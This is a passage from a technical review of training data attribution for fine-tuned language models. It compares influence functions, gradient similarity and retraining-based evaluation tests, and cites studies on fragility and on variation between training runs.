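For almost every test sentence, the same two training texts had the largest effects: "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", which is negative, and "a fresh infusion", which is positive. A few training examples may dominate the rankings for every prediction because the finished model is more sensitive to them than to others, rather than because the method is faulty. The gradient cosine's normalisation would then remove a real difference between examples. In most of Wei and colleagues' experiments, the plain dot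 product matched the effects of further training better than the cosine did.

### What influence functions approximate

Bae and colleagues define a third target, which is closer still to what influence functions compute. Write θ₀ for the trained parameters and f for the model's raw scores. The target is the set of parameters θ, starting from θ₀, that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ(θ₀)) − L(z)/n + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

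D measures how far the model's outputs on a training example have moved. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were, the second raises the loss on the removed example z, and the third is the damping penalty. Because the first term uses the model's own predictions instead of the true labels, unfinished training no longer affects the result.

They deleted 20 random training images, one at a time, from the training data of each of five handwritten-digit networks, and compared influence scores with the change in test loss under each definition.

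| What the influence scores are compared with | Rank correlation, lowest to highest of the five networks |
|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Retraining from the trained parameters | −0.51 to 0.58 |
| Bae and colleagues' target | 0.52 to 0.99 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation of 0.4 can easily arise by chance, but the last row clearly differs from the first. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of deleting examples and retraining, and argue that this is enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled data.

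Wei and colleagues fairly object that this target was designed to be close to influence functions. A good match shows that the approximations in the formula and the solver are accurate, which helps someone debugging LiSSA, but not that deleting the top-ranked examples would change a prediction. In Bae and colleagues' small transformer, their network most like BERT, unfinished training was the largest source of mismatch, and fine-tuning also usually stops early.

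The formula also becomes less accurate when many examples are removed together. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they deleted a larger share of the data. Tests that remove 500 or 1,000 examples from BERT's training set therefore go beyond what the formula is designed to estimate, and a method may do well in them partly for reasons other than the accuracy of its individual scores.

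### Fragility in deep networks

The best-known criticism is *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). Its first experiment used a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. Influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the effects measured by retraining when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but only 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Since the Hessian was exact, a better solver could not have prevented the lower correlations.

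On handwritten digits, the linear correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 in ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, fewer than the top five layers of BERT. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, both correlations were below 0.15.

The evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10, several of the larger networks did better without weight decay than with it. Bae and colleagues, using a different measure of error, found that depth had no strong effect and that linearisation error was smaller in wider networks. Basu and colleagues tested no text models, so their results are a reason to check influence scores on BERT but don't prove that the scores fail there.

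Their ground truth also has problems. They started from the trained parameters and trained for a small fraction of the original time, so they measured something closer to further training than to retraining from scratch. On ImageNet, two more passes over the full dataset, with nothing removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.68. Wei and colleagues' subtraction step is meant to remove this kind of drift.

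The criticism applies mainly to estimates over several layers. The main weakness of last-layer influence is that it holds the features fixed, and a more accurate formula for that layer cannot correct this.

### Variation between training runs

Even a perfect estimate of a training example's influence on one model may not hold for another. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained each model many times with and without each training image. They used p-values to test whether the effect of removing the image was larger than the variation between runs. A p-value near zero means chance is an unlikely explanation for the effect.

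When only the order of the data varied, the average p-value on a three-digit task was 0.025 for a two-layer network and 0.786 for a large vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA. Pure noise should give an average of about 0.5, so the test may be too conservative, and the figures are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures. The training set had only 150 images. Still, the vision transformer is the model most similar to a fine-tuned BERT, and its results were unstable even though every run started from the same weights.

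Nguyen and colleagues also compared the average score for each pair of training and test images with the average effect of removing the training image. For the small network trained on digits, no method's scores correlated with these effects, although influence and gradient dot products correlated strongly with each other in absolute terms. Agreement between those two methods on BERT is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

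Gradient cosine scores can also stay consistent across training runs when the true effect of removing an example varies. When the starting weights varied, the cosine had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, while the true effect of removal had one of 0.331. Consistent rankings from two BERT fine-tuning runs are therefore evidence that the method is stable, but not necessarily that the effect of deleting those examples is.

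Recent studies, including *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), have found the same problem in language models. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 86 and 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic. Rankings of individual blocks of training text had a rank correlation of at most 0.09 between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. But the kinds of text with the strongest effects, such as worked examples, stayed the same. These models were trained from scratch and were not classifiers. If the result carries over to BERT, a finding such as "pairs with high word overlap drive this error" will be more dependable than the claim that one particular pair does.

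They also tested the dot product of gradients from a single checkpoint, and its scores had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. A method that differentiates through the training steps reached correlations of 0.57 to 0.99 over short stretches of training, but it needs access to the training process, and its correlation fell to about 0.2 over the full run of the smaller model.

One remedy is to define influence through a hypothesis test that accounts for training randomness, as Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) do in *f-INE*. Their method estimates this influence in a single training run. They used it to find poisoned examples in the data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model than BERT.

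### Matching the test to the need

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that attribution methods and their evaluations have largely developed separately, because exact answers require retraining. This leaves users with many tests that measure different things.

| What the user wants to know | Suitable test | Test that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Would deleting these texts change the prediction? | Remove them and retrain from scratch with several seeds | Correlation with another scoring method |
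| How sensitive is this finished model to an example? | Further training, averaged over many orderings | Retraining from scratch |
| Does the model rely on a shortcut in the data? | A known pattern, such as word overlap on HANS | Recovery of near-copies |
| Is there a near-copy in the training set? | Recovery of slightly altered training texts | Removal and retraining |
| Which labels are wrong? | Flip some labels and try to find them, or clean the data and measure accuracy | Removal tests on single predictions |
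| Does a fast program reproduce a slow one? | Overlap of the top examples over the full training set | Correlation over a small random sample |

A removal test is more convincing if it accounts for random variation between training runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 test examples that five separately trained models all classify correctly. After removing the top-ranked training examples, it retrains with three seeds and counts a success only if the test example is misclassified on average. These steps exclude predictions that were likely to change anyway.

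The number of examples to remove depends on the task. *DATE-LM* includes a test in which some training texts contain a planted error, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Removing only the ten top-ranked texts for each entity and retraining made the model repeat the errors less often, and the reduction was larger with attribution methods than with the baselines. A model learns a particular false fact from only a few texts, but a sentiment classifier learns to recognize praise from thousands of reviews, so a removal test on sentiment has to remove more examples before the effect exceeds the noise.

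Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of a fifth of their 50 SST-2 training sentences and tried to find the mislabelled ones by further training. The area under the ROC curve was 0.995, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. This result validates further training but not the approximations to it that need less computation. If they flipped the labels only after fine-tuning the classifier, as their description suggests, the errors might have been just as easy to find from the training loss alone.

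*Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) tests whether cleaning the training data produces a better classifier, using models with 125 million parameters on SST-2 and three other tasks. For each baseline method, it removes every training example with a negative score and retrains on the rest. This test measures the benefit of the whole cleaning step, so a method can do well even if it explains single predictions poorly.

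Methods can also be tested with the linear datamodeling score, which uses the same set of retrained models for every method and test example. It is the kind of correlation with models trained on random subsets that Li and colleagues used for GPT2-small. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, validates its methods this way with 400 retrainings of a fine-tuned GPT-2. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), which used 100 subsets and a language model with 500 million parameters, similarity between specially trained representations scored higher than LoGRA on all four datasets. Similarity can therefore predict the results of retraining, at least when the representations are trained for that purpose.

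None of the BERT studies above used this test, although it would take little computing time. At the Hugging Face speed for a V100, fine-tuning BERT on 100 random halves of the 6,920 SST-2 examples would take about 45 minutes, or under four hours with five seeds per half. Researchers could then use the same models to compare top-layer influence, last-layer influence and representation similarity on any number of test sentences.
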